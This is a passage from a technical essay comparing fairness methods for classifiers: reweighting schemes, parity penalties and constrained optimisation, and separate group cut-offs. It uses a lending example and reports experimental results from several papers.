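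The remaining gap is the difference between those two approval rates multiplied by the difference in base rates, here 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. It grows as the model becomes more accurate, reaching 20 points for a perfect model. A lender that wants approvals to follow repayment may welcome this, but a lender that must meet a parity target needs stronger weights.

### Updating the weights from the measured gap

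Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, add the adjustable setting that Kamiran and Calders's weights lack. They also justify weights differently, by assuming that fair labels once existed and that a biased process, such as a prejudiced loan officer's judgements, distorted them. They assume this distortion was the smallest that could produce the observed unfairness. They measure its size with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

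Under these assumptions, for demographic parity, the recorded odds of a positive label in group g equal the fair odds multiplied by exp(−β_g), where β_g measures the bias against the group. Giving the group's positive examples exp(β_g) times the weight of its negative ones therefore restores the fair odds. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the fair labels, although with a somewhat different mix of people.

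Nobody knows β_g in advance, so the algorithm finds it by repeated training:

1. Set β_g to 0 for every group and train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Measure each group's violation, Δ_g = r_g − r, which is its selection rate minus the overall rate.
3. Replace β_g with β_g − αΔ_g, where α is a step size.
4. Give the group's positive examples the weight exp(β_g)/(1 + exp(β_g)) and its negative examples the weight 1/(1 + exp(β_g)).
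5. Train again with the new weights and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the first classifier selects 30% of A and 50% of B, so the violations are −0.16 and +0.04. With α = 1, β becomes 0.16 for A and −0.04 for B. In A, positive examples then have a weight of 0.54 and negative examples 0.46. In B, positive examples have a weight of 0.49 and negative examples 0.51. If A's selection rate is still too low after retraining, its β rises again.

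In a correctly specified group-aware logistic model, β_g is the shift in the group's log-odds. Kamiran and Calders's weights thus amount to a single guess at this shift, 0.69 for A and −0.16 for B, which is not revised based on the model's predictions.

Jiang and Nachum's weights closely resemble the penalty's. Doubling them doesn't change which model is best, and it makes each group's two weights average 1. With β at 0.85 for A and −0.20 for B, the doubled weights are 1.4 and 0.6 in A and 0.9 and 1.1 in B. A parity penalty with μ = 0.08 imposes the same weights on a classifier that counts mistakes. However, the exponential form keeps every weight above zero, so no label flips.

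Experimental support for Jiang and Nachum's method is mixed. *FORML* (Yan, Seto and Apostoloff, 2022) tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a model that predicted whether a face had the label "attractive". The true positive rates of men and women differed by 24.6 points with the method's weights and 24.9 points with equal weights, a negligible change given standard errors of about 1.6. The method did better on images of handwritten digits with 20% of the training labels changed to "2", where the disparity fell from 8.6 to 7.7 points. Both results concern true positive rates, not demographic parity.

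FORML learns a separate weight for every training example. At each step, the algorithm makes a trial update to the model and measures the unfairness on a small held-out set. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the unfairness, and updates the model again with the new weights. On CelebA, the disparity fell to 22.3 points, and accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 81.7% for equal weights. With only five runs and a standard error of 1.7, the improvement could be partly chance. The per-example weights are also harder for a designer to inspect than four weights in a table.

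### From a constraint to a set of weights

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, start from the constrained problem that also underlies parity penalties and turn it into weights that change during training. Their method requires a fairness measure that is a sum of error rates multiplied by constants. Demographic parity qualifies, because a group's selection rate is its base rate minus the positives the model misses plus the negatives it wrongly approves:

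$$r_g = \pi_g - \pi_g\,\mathrm{FNR}_g + (1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

FNR is the share of the group's positives that the model rejects, and FPR is the share of its negatives that the model approves. For A, the selection rate is 0.3 − 0.3 FNR + 0.7 FPR. The parity constraint can therefore be merged with the overall error, which is a weighted sum of the same error rates. Each combination of group and outcome, k, ends up with the weight

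$$w_k = P(k) + \sum_{j} C_{jk}\,m_j$$

where P(k) is its share of the data, the m's are the multipliers on the constraints and the C's are constants that follow from the fairness measure. Dividing by P(k) gives the weight of one example.

On every small batch, FairGrad measures how far each group is from parity and adds 0.01 times this violation to the multiplier. It then recomputes the weights and takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. FairGrad computes the violation from the model's decisions, so the weights respond to selection rates rather than average scores. At any moment, two people in group A who both repaid have the same weight, whatever their scores.

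Unlike a squared penalty, FairGrad does not weaken as the gap closes, because its multipliers accumulate past violations and keep their values when the gap reaches zero. The model can therefore settle at parity, although Maheshwari and Perrot note that they have no formal guarantee of this.

A designer can also set the largest acceptable violation directly, which gives more control than adjusting λ by trial and error. On CelebA, the average violation in FairGrad's models was at or below the chosen limit in tests of accuracy parity, equal true positive rates and equalized odds.

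FairGrad allows weights to become negative, which gives up one of the attractions of explicit weights. Maheshwari and Perrot prove that negative weights are sometimes necessary for accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in all groups. Suppose the lowest achievable error in one group is 20%, and the model that achieves it has an error of 10% in the other. The error rates can be equal only if the model makes more mistakes in the second group, which a positive weight never rewards.

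### Does a penalty ignore merit?

The best-known argument for weights over penalties begins with a flaw in demographic parity. Xi and Yu write that the criterion "promotes laziness", because a developer can satisfy it without getting better at judging people in each group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) describes a deliberate version, in which a lender could approve unqualified members of a group to achieve parity and later cite their defaults as a reason to discriminate. Hardt, Price and Srebro point out that a model could approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without bad intentions if the designer has little data on one of the groups.

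A parity penalty is open to this objection because it ignores recorded outcomes. Under explicit weights, the label determines both the direction and the size of each example's pull. The table below compares the upward push that each method adds to ordinary training on the log-odds of people in A, using a penalty on average scores with k = 0.4 and Kamiran and Calders's weights.

| Score in A | Penalty, repaid or defaulted | Weights, repaid | Weights, defaulted |
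|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The weights help a repayer with a score of 0.1 more than ten times as much as the penalty does. If the features contain a sign of creditworthiness that the model does not yet use, the weights make it more valuable to learn.

The advantage is smaller than the top row suggests, though. A score of 0.9 for a defaulter in A is a serious mistake, and the weights considerably weaken the correction. When the scores are calibrated, the pushes on repayers and defaulters with the same score s average 0.76 × s(1 − s). This has the same form as the penalty's push, with k at 0.76 instead of 0.4. So at the start of the adjustment, the weights treat people with a given score, on average, as a stronger penalty would.

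The penalised objective also contains the ordinary loss, which depends on labels. Approving people in A at random would produce a high ordinary loss, so a moderate penalty would not favour that solution if the model could separate good risks from bad ones. The objection is strongest when the penalty is large enough to make some effective weights negative, because it then raises some defaulters' scores despite their labels. Positive weights can weaken the downward pull on a defaulter's score but cannot reverse it.

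### What the experiments compare

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on census records of 48,842 Americans, with an income above $50,000 as the positive outcome. A decision tree trained on the original data had a parity gap of 16.5 points between men and women. Deleting the sex column left a gap of 16.7 points, because other columns carry much of the same information. Preferential sampling, with sex available for prediction, reduced the gap to 3.3 points and accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

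The plain weights were the least intrusive method, but on these data they produced a worse trade-off between parity and error than massaging or preferential sampling. Kamiran and Calders also compared the best results of their preprocessing methods with two learning algorithms that had fairness built in, though neither was a modern parity penalty. Preprocessing clearly beat a modified naive Bayes classifier and performed about as well as a specialised decision tree.

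*FairReweighing* does compare its method with penalised and constrained ones, but its criterion is separation, which requires that predictions not depend on the group among people with the same outcome. Xi and Yu extend Kamiran and Calders's formula to numerical outcomes, such as grades, where almost no two people share a value. They replace the counts in the formula with estimates of how densely people cluster around each combination of group and outcome. They measure separation with a ratio that equals 1 when the criterion is met.

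On records of 22,407 law students, with race as the group and first-year grades as the outcome, the ratio was 1.24 without correction. The weights reduced it to 1.03, and the three rival methods reduced it to 1.10 to 1.11. The mean squared error was 0.074 with the weights and 0.073 to 0.075 with the rival methods. On crime data for 1,994 US communities, the ratio was 1.58 without correction, 1.10 with the weights, and 1.13 to 1.17 with the rival methods. The error with the weights was 0.024, the same as with the two best rival methods.

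The weights reduced violations of separation more than the other methods did, with similar error. Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the other methods was designed for separation, and one targets demographic parity. The comparison does not show which method would close a parity gap with the smallest increase in error.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures demographic parity and three other criteria. Its method trains an ordinary model, then estimates how each training example affects the loss in each group. The estimate uses an influence function, which approximates how the model's parameters would change if one example's weight changed slightly. The method then lowers the weights of examples that widen the disparity, within limits on lost accuracy, and retrains the model. A weight can fall to 0, which removes the example, but never rises above 1.

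The researchers used seven data sets on subjects from bank marketing to medical care. With logistic regression, individual weights reduced the parity gap by 53.8% on average. The table gives their neural-network results for the five data sets where the original gap was above 10 points. It also includes a simpler scheme that weights each combination of group and label by the inverse of its frequency.

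| Data set | Gap and accuracy, no correction | Gap and accuracy, IFFair | Gap and accuracy, inverse frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 13.5 points, 76.0% | 4.0 points, 79.0% | 25.3 points, 76.0% |
| Census income | 19.3 points, 84.2% | 17.3 points, 84.1% | 20.2 points, 80.3% |
| Reoffending | 16.0 points, 62.0% | 8.4 points, 61.7% | 3.7 points, 59.2% |
| Community crime | 43.2 points, 81.0% | 38.2 points, 79.5% | 32.0 points, 74.4% |
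| Medical care use | 11.6 points, 85.2% | 7.1 points, 85.2% | 8.7 points, 78.5% |

IFFair reduces accuracy only slightly, but it leaves most of the gap on the census and crime data. Inverse-frequency weights closed more of the gap on two data sets but reduced accuracy much more, and they nearly doubled the gap on the German credit data. Choosing weights carefully clearly matters. But the study compares IFFair only with methods that preprocess the data, not with parity penalties, so the results cannot show that weights are more efficient than penalties.

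Maheshwari and Perrot come closer to a direct test by comparing FairGrad with other reweighting schemes, two constraint-based methods (including Agarwal and colleagues'), and adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the group. No method was consistently best across ten data sets and four fairness criteria. FairGrad was generally the fairest, with a small loss of accuracy, usually no more than 2 percentage points compared with an unconstrained model.

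That small loss partly reflects how the researchers chose among trained models. For each method, they took the fairest model whose validation accuracy was within 3 points of that method's best, which ruled out large losses. In a separate test on demographic parity, they adjusted an existing image model that classified faces by gender, with race as the protected attribute. The average departure from parity fell from 4.5 to 1.1 points, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0%. In that test, they compared their method only with ordinary training.

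## The case for penalties and constraints

Kamiran and Calders's weights can leave a model well short of parity because they do not respond to its predictions. If parity is the goal, a method that measures the gap in the predictions, corrects it and measures again should get closer. Supporters of penalties and constraints can accept that such a method is a form of reweighting. They object to setting the weights before anyone knows how the model will respond to them.

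### Balanced labels, unchanged gap

Suppose a lender can distinguish only two kinds of applicant from its data. In both groups, safe applicants repay 60% of the time and risky ones 10%. Safe applicants make up 40% of group A and 80% of group B, which gives the usual base rates of 30% and 50%. The most accurate model approves the safe applicants and rejects the risky ones, so its selection rates differ by 40 percentage points.

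Kamiran and Calders's weights move the cut-off on the true probability to about 33% in A and 54% in B. Safe applicants are still above both cut-offs and risky ones below both, so no decision changes. The gap is still 40 points, even though group and outcome are now independent in the weighted data.

A constrained method would keep raising the penalty coefficient, μ, until the gap changes. Here the best classifier stays the same until μ reaches 0.16. At that value, approving a risky applicant in A reduces the penalty by 0.8, which exactly offsets the extra mistakes (an average of 0.9 per approval, against 0.1 per rejection). Approving a safe applicant in B adds 0.2 to the penalty, which cancels the benefit of the approval. Just above μ = 0.16, the best classifier approves everybody in A and nobody in B.

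So no penalty strength gives parity with a single classifier, but a random mixture of two does. If the lender randomly assigns five in seven applicants to the ordinary classifier and the rest to the extreme one, both groups have a selection rate of 57%. The error rate rises from 31.6% to 38.0%, the smallest increase any method could achieve here. The drawback is that a lottery decides some applications.

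### Raising the price on the violated constraint

Agarwal and colleagues find such prices and mixtures with an algorithm called exponentiated gradient. The designer chooses ε, the largest acceptable distance between any group's selection rate and the overall rate. Each group then has two constraints, because its rate must be neither too high nor too low, and each constraint has its own multiplier. The designer also sets B, a cap on the sum of the multipliers. The algorithm works as follows:

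1. Give every constraint k a running total, θ_k, of zero.
2. Turn the running totals into multipliers with the formula below.
3. Convert the multipliers into costs, and the costs into weights and labels, then train a classifier on them.
4. Measure by how much this classifier violates each constraint, and add that amount, times a step size η, to the constraint's running total.
5. Average all the classifiers so far into a random mixture. Stop if neither a different classifier nor different multipliers could change the objective by more than a small amount ν. Otherwise return to step 2.

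$$\lambda_k = \frac{B\,e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Because the update is exponential, a repeatedly violated constraint gets a growing share of the bound B. In the first round all the multipliers are equal, so each group's two multipliers cancel and the first classifier is trained without a parity adjustment. Suppose it selects 30% of group A and 50% of group B. With ε = 0, B = 1 and η = 1, the next round lowers the loss for each approval in group A by 0.27 and raises it by 0.07 in group B. The second classifier therefore trains with weights of 1.27 for group A's repayers, 0.73 for its defaulters, 0.93 for group B's repayers and 1.07 for its defaulters. If group A's selection rate is still too low, the reduction in loss for its approvals grows.

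Each round thus uses an explicit table of four weights that anyone can read. Jiang and Nachum's method and FairGrad also update weights from measured violations, so their successes support the case for penalties and constraints as much as the case for explicit weights. For these methods, whether the designer fixes the weights in advance or updates them from the measured gap matters more than whether the method is labeled "penalty" or "weights".

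The algorithm has guarantees that fixed weights lack. On the training data, the final mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best mixture that meets the constraints, and it violates each constraint by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. These bounds can be loose: with B = 10 and ν = 0.05, they allow 10 percentage points of extra error and an 11-point violation. The worst-case number of rounds for two groups is then about a million, but the algorithm checks its stopping rule every round, so it can finish much sooner. The guarantees also assume that each round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which training a logistic regression on the log loss does not ensure.

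### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm on four data sets, with logistic regression and with gradient-boosted decision trees:

| Data set | Examples | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS (US defendants) | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law School | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex |

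They trained on three quarters of each data set and tested on the rest, with values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. The competing methods were Kamiran and Calders's weights, their relabelling method, and a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs separately for each group. All of them could use group membership when predicting.

The algorithm matched or beat the others in almost all cases. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though error rose more on the Dutch census data. Relabelling often produced models with both higher error and greater disparity than a model from another method. Kamiran and Calders's weights produced models on the accuracy-parity frontier, "but often with substantial disparity".

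Whether this result is a defeat for explicit weights, as it is often read, depends on the meaning of "efficient". The weights reduced the parity gap well relative to the error they added, but they did not let the designer choose the size of the remaining gap. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues added a setting that scales the weights between 1 and Kamiran and Calders's values, and the resulting curves often overlapped with the algorithm's. They did not try weights stronger than the formula prescribes, which a designer with a large remaining gap would need.

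Agarwal and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method without feedback, which trains one classifier for each value in a grid of adjustments and lets the designer pick the one with the best trade-off. On test data it did almost exactly as well as the full algorithm, so trying a range of fixed weights may be enough for two groups. For four groups, such as combinations of sex and race, the grid for demographic parity has three dimensions, and they judged that searching it would take too much computation.

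### Weights that lead to equalized odds

In a footnote, Agarwal and colleagues place Kamiran and Calders's weights on the grid for equalized odds, which helps explain the remaining gaps. For equalized odds, Agarwal's method makes separate adjustments for positive and negative outcomes. Within each outcome, the adjustments must cancel across the groups, so neither the repayers' total weight nor the defaulters' changes. Kamiran and Calders's weights meet this condition. Their weighted counts for repayers, 92 in A and 368 in B, add up to the original 460, and those for defaulters, 108 and 432, add up to the original 540. The parity penalty with μ = 0.08 instead reduces these totals to 444 and 524. Kamiran and Calders's weights therefore suit equalized odds, which allows a parity gap.

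Group weights can have the same result. In *Implementing Fairness in AI Classification*, Souverain, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe FairDream, a software package that detects disparities and corrects them by giving more weight to disadvantaged groups. They set it to pursue demographic parity between two age groups in the Adult data. The package trained five models with different weights and kept the one with the best combined score for accuracy and parity. In that model, an error on a younger person counted eight times as much as an error on an older one.

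| | Ages 17–29, before | Ages 17–29, after | Ages 29–37, before | Ages 29–37, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 12% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 3% | 20% | 4% |

The parity gap fell only from 54 to 43 points, while the error rates of the two groups became nearly equal. Souverain and colleagues explain that the weight of eight also applies to younger people with low incomes, so wrongly predicting a high income for one of them greatly increases the loss. The weights reward accuracy within the group, and an accurate model selects each group at roughly its base rate, here 15% and 65%.

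The weights probably do not account for the whole change. The older group's false positive rate fell from 20% to 4% even though errors on that group now counted relatively less. A different cut-off could explain part of that drop.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* tests weights that do change during training. Boosting builds a model from many very simple ones, here decision trees that ask a single question, and after each round it raises the weights of the examples that the model gets wrong. The paper's method then moves these weights to the closest set that satisfies a fairness condition and trains the next tree on the result. The paper gives no formal guarantee that the resulting classifier is fair. Its main table reports accuracy and the gap in true positive rates, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

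| Method | Adult | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 85.4%, 18.5 points | 74.5%, 9.7 points | 66.9%, 18.8 points |
| Kamiran and Calders's weights | 85.3%, 11.5 points | 74.9%, 5.7 points | 66.2%, 17.9 points |
| Projected boosting, tight limit | 80.4%, 2.9 points | 73.5%, 6.3 points | 66.0%, 16.9 points |
| Exponentiated gradient | 76.1%, 0.0 points | 70.0%, 0.0 points | 58.6%, 5.0 points |

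Meeting a condition on the weights narrowed the gap a lot on Adult but barely at all on COMPAS. The Adult result is hard to interpret because training stopped after about five trees instead of 100, and a model that simple may have smaller gaps for other reasons. For demographic parity, the paper's condition equalises the groups' total weights whatever the labels, so in effect it applies a group weight. It reduced the parity gap on Adult and German credit, but the largest reductions required very tight limits. Kamiran and Calders's weights were often competitive, while exponentiated gradient could reach smaller gaps with a larger loss of accuracy.

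### Parity by giving everybody the same answer

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the case for constraints. Exponentiated gradient reached a gap of exactly zero on Adult and German credit, with no variation across the ten splits. About 76% of people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and 70% of the German customers are good risks, so a model that gives everybody the more common answer would have almost exactly the reported accuracies. The algorithm probably produced such a model, which is useless even though it perfectly satisfies demographic parity and equal true positive rates.

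Souverain and colleagues found a similar failure when they compared FairDream with the grid version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. In one test with a random forest, the grid method predicted a high income for every woman. An excessive penalty would be expected to produce this result, because women make up about a third of the Adult data and a penalty on the gap larger than that share turns every woman's label positive. Across 16 corrections, the grid method left the smaller parity gap in nine cases and FairDream in seven. The grid method's area under the ROC curve averaged 59%, compared with about 78% for FairDream and 79% for the uncorrected models. This measure is the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, and guessing gives 50%.

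These results conflict with the 2018 experiments, where the grid version worked well. One plausible reason is that Souverain and colleagues tried only ten models per correction, so their grid may have been too coarse to include the useful penalties. As the example of safe and risky applicants shows, a tiny increase in the penalty can change the best classifier from one with a 40-point gap to one that approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other.

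Nakamoto and colleagues also got poor results from Agarwal and colleagues' methods in their study of kidney patients, which compared true positive rates for Black, Hispanic non-white, Asian and white patients. Without any correction, logistic regression flagged 38% of the patients who went on to kidney failure. Exponentiated gradient flagged 14% or 4% of them, depending on the limit, and the grid version flagged 83% but had an overall accuracy of only 40%. Only about 4% of the 67,901 patients progressed to kidney failure, so a model that flags nobody is 96% accurate, and an algorithm that minimises the number of mistakes tends to flag very few patients. The poor results are at least partly due to this objective, which counts a missed case and a false alarm equally even though a missed case matters far more here.

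### Choosing the strength of a penalty

Critics of penalties say that λ has no obvious meaning and that setting it requires repeated training. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, confirmed this on the Adult and Law School data, where the strength of a squared parity penalty had a complicated relationship with the resulting gap. On the Law School data, a stronger penalty sometimes left a larger gap, which they attribute to the optimisation problem becoming harder to solve.

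They propose a hard constraint: the designer sets the required ratio of selection rates, such as the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, and the training algorithm looks for the most accurate model that meets it. At each step the algorithm replaces the constraint with a straight-line approximation and moves the model's parameters in the best direction that this approximation allows.

On Adult, where even a perfect model would have a ratio of only 0.36, the constrained neural network was 81.4% accurate at a required ratio of 0.8 and 80.8% accurate at 0.9. On the Law School data, it was 90.1% accurate at 0.8, but predicting that everyone passes the bar exam already gives 89.1%. These are training-data figures, though Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data. Training was slow, averaging 380 minutes per run on Adult with their preferred method and a laptop processor, but they argue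 that the time saved on tuning more than makes up for the slow training.

Nakamoto and colleagues keep the penalty but automate the choice of its strength. The designer chooses a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how much fairness matters relative to accuracy. The software draws random sets of penalty strengths, one for each group, and trains a model with each set. It then scores each model on held-out data by

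$$-\left[\alpha\,\frac{U}{U_0} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_0 - A}{A_0 - 0.5}\right]$$

where U is the model's unfairness, A is its accuracy, and U₀ and A₀ are the values without a penalty. The highest score wins. With α = 0.5, a model that halves the unfairness can therefore afford to lose half of the distance between the original accuracy and 50%.

In the kidney data, the best models reduced the average shortfall in true positive rates relative to white patients from 7 points to 1, while accuracy stayed at 95%. The shortfall disappeared for Black and Hispanic non-white patients, but for Asian patients, who were 2% of the sample, it fell only from 15 points to 10. In simulations with three moderately sized groups, setting α = 0.5 reduced unfairness by 8 points and accuracy by 3. These results are for true positive rates; a parity penalty would also have to work against the difference in base rates.

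### Loose and tight stand-ins for the gap

Khatti and colleagues also tested how much harm results from approximating the gap in decisions poorly. When they replaced the cut-off with an ordinary S-shaped curve, the trained models satisfied the smoothed constraint but fell far short of the required ratio of selection rates. When they made the curve 50 times steeper, the actual ratio closely matched the required one.

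The reasoning is that a steep curve gives almost everybody a value near 0 or 1. If every value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the smoothed gap is at most ε, the gap in actual decisions is at most about ε + γ when both are small. For example, if ε is 2 percentage points and γ is 3, the gap in decisions is at most about 5 points. The covariance between group membership and the model's output, another common stand-in for the decision gap, gives no such bound because one person with an extreme output can offset many others.

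Steep curves are nonconvex, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution, unlike in logistic regression with positive weights. Khatti and colleagues found that steep curves caused no difficulty with their algorithm, but they tested only two data sets. When they required both a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 and a second fairness condition on the Adult data set, accuracy fell to 75.7%, almost exactly the accuracy of predicting a low income for everybody.

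### Ignoring gaps that could be chance

A method that responds to measured gaps can also respond to noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* deals with this by penalising only the part of a gap that is too large for chance to explain. At each step, it uses a standard statistical test to compare a subgroup's smoothed selection rate with everybody else's, and penalises any excess above a threshold of about two standard errors. A second, very small penalty applies to all gaps so that training does not stall when a gap is close to the threshold.

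The average subgroup in the paper's version of the Adult data has about 20 training examples. If a model selects 35% of such a subgroup and 50% of everyone else, the 15-point gap is below the threshold of about 21 points, so the main penalty has little effect on it. In a subgroup of 2,000, the threshold would be about 2 points, so the penalty would apply to most of the gap.

The paper compares methods by the lowest log loss they reach while at least halving the unfairness that chance cannot explain, measured in true positive rates:

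| Data set | Penalty with threshold | Plain squared penalty | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 | Did not halve it |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | Did not halve it |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | Did not halve it |
| Taiwan credit | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.626 |
| US health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

The new penalty did best on all five data sets, though its lead over the plain penalty was small except on Adult. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the measure of unfairness excludes the same small gaps as the penalty. In a separate test of the threshold's effect on German credit, the log loss at a λ of 20 stayed near 0.53 with the threshold but rose to 0.69 without it. A model that gives everybody a score of 0.5 also has a log loss of 0.69.

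The threshold matters less for demographic parity, which uses everyone in a subgroup instead of only those with positive outcomes. The samples are therefore larger, and more of the gaps are already distinguishable from chance. In the smallest groups, a real disparity can be too uncertain to pass the threshold, and the penalty then does almost nothing to correct it.

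## The case for separate thresholds by group

A lender that knows each applicant's group and true probability of repaying can reach parity by setting a different cut-off for each group, without a penalty or weights. Supporters of this method see penalties and explicit weights as indirect ways of moving the same two cut-offs. They argue that setting the cut-offs directly adds the fewest errors for a given parity gap and gives the designer the most control.

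### The most accurate cut-offs

Suppose an applicant repays with true probability η. Approving the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η. If only mistakes matter, the lender should approve everybody with η of at least one half. A parity constraint adds the cost δ to each approval, so approval is the better choice when 1 − η + δ is no more than η:

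$$\eta \ge \frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

With μ at 0.08, δ is −0.4 in A and +0.1 in B. The cut-offs are therefore 0.30 in A and 0.55 in B. A's cut-off moves by 0.20 and B's by only 0.05, because A has a quarter as many people. Weighted by the groups' shares of the data, the two movements cancel:

$$p_A\left(t_A - \tfrac12\right) + p_B\left(t_B - \tfrac12\right) = 0$$

where t is a group's cut-off. This balance keeps errors to a minimum. Approving somebody in A with a probability of 0.30 adds 0.4 expected mistakes and narrows the gap by 0.5 points. Rejecting somebody in B with a probability of 0.55 adds 0.1 expected mistakes and narrows the gap by 0.125 points. Both changes cost 0.8 mistakes per point. If the lender moved both cut-offs equally, to 0.40 and 0.60, the last point would cost 0.4 mistakes in A but 1.6 in B. Lowering A's cut-off further and moving B's back towards one half would then give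 the same gap with fewer mistakes.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that, for any limit on the gap, the most accurate classifier of any complexity has a cut-off of ½ − t/(2p) in the group with the lower selection rate and ½ + t/(2p) in the other, where t plays the role of μ. The best t is the smallest one that brings the gap within the limit. In the loan example, A's cut-off reaches zero at t = 0.2, when the lender approves everybody in A, so B's cut-off never needs to rise above 0.625.

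The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on which statistical test detects the most real effects for a given rate of false alarms. Accuracy and the parity gap are both sums over the people the classifier approves, so the best classifier approves people whose contribution to accuracy is large enough relative to their effect on the gap.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that true probabilities vary smoothly, so almost nobody is exactly at a cut-off. The earlier example of safe and risky applicants breaks this assumption. At μ = 0.16, the cut-offs are 0.10 in A and 0.60 in B, which are the probabilities of A's risky applicants and B's safe ones. Zeng and colleagues' general version allows random decisions for people at a cut-off. The lender could approve two thirds of A's risky applicants by lottery, which would raise A's selection rate to 80%, the same as B's. The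 error rate would be 38.0%, the same as with the random mixture of two classifiers, but nobody in B would lose an approval.

### The cut-offs that weights imply

If positive examples in a group have weight w₁ and negative ones w₀, the best classifier for the weighted data approves its members whose true probability of a positive label is at least w₀/(w₀ + w₁). This assumes a group-aware model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities.

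| Weights | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B | Sum in the balance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Group weights of 2.5 and 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kamiran and Calders's weights | 0.335 | 0.54 | −0.001 |
| Penalty with μ = 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |

Kamiran and Calders's weights nearly satisfy the balance condition, although their formula isn't designed to minimise errors. The weights give almost the same cut-offs as a penalty with μ at about 0.065, so the resulting model is close to the accuracy-parity frontier, but with whatever gap a penalty of that strength leaves. This fits the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, in which these weights often produced models on the frontier that still had substantial gaps.

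The near-balance follows from the formula, which sets the log-odds of each group's cut-off to the log-odds of the group's base rate minus those of the overall rate. When base rates are fairly similar, the distance between a cut-off and one half is roughly proportional to the difference between the group's base rate and the overall rate, and those differences always average to zero across the population. The approximation gets worse as the base rates move apart. If they were 5% in A and 50% in B, the weights would give cut-offs of 0.07 and 0.59, but the cut-off in A that balances 0.59 in B is 0.14.

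A group weight leaves both cut-offs at one half because it multiplies the loss from a wrong approval and the loss from a wrong rejection by the same number. It can still change a group-blind model, though not necessarily in the intended direction. Suppose applicants with a certain income and payment history repay 30% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, and 20% of these applicants belong to A. Without weights, a group-blind model scores them all 0.54 and approves them. If group weights make A and B count equally, the score falls to 0.45 and the model rejects them all, including those in A.

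Zeng and colleagues also show how to turn the cut-offs into weights. A designer multiplies the number of positive examples in each group by 1 − t, where t is the group's cut-off, and the number of negative examples by t, then trains an ordinary model. With unlimited data, the result is the most accurate classifier at that gap. The factors are 0.7 and 0.3 for A, and 0.45 and 0.55 for B. Doubling them gives 1.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1, the same weights the penalty imposes. With the right settings, the penalty, the group-and-label weights and the cut-offs therefore all lead to the same decisions if the model takes group as an input and learns the true probabilities.

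### Training once and then searching

Cut-offs require the least training of the three methods. The designer trains one ordinary model with group membership among its inputs, then tries values of t on the finished scores. The gap never grows as t rises from zero towards the value that gives parity, so repeatedly halving the range of candidates finds the right t quickly. Zeng and colleagues' resampling method uses the same search but needs a new model for every t, and a penalty needs a new model for every λ.

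Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, measured how closely this kind of search meets a target. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times on the Adult census data:

| Largest gap allowed | Average gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.8 points | 79.1% |
| 4 points | 3.3 points | 79.7% |
| 10 points | 9.6 points | 80.5% |
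| 14 points | 13.5 points | 80.8% |

The gaps varied little between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

However, when the constraint affects decisions, the designer has to estimate the cut-offs from a finite sample, and the 2024 minimax paper proves that this can add error that no method can avoid. The smallest achievable excess error depends on whichever is harder to estimate, the cut-offs or the probabilities.

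Separate cut-offs also leave the scores unchanged. Under Kamiran and Calders's weights, an applicant in A with a true probability of 0.3 gets a score of 0.46, which a lender could not use to set an interest rate. With separate cut-offs, the score remains 0.3 and only the decision changes.

### More than two groups

With more than two groups, each has its own cut-off, and Zeng and colleagues prove that under exact parity the movements still cancel when weighted by the groups' shares. Their general rule also covers other costs and fairness criteria:

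$$\eta \ge \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{2}\,w$$

where w is the amount that approving a person adds to the measured disparity. For demographic parity, w is the same for everybody in a group, because all approvals count alike. For equal true positive rates, w is proportional to η, because only approvals of people who repay count. If wrong approvals cost more than wrong rejections, the starting point moves from one half to a higher cut-off and the parity adjustment is added to it.

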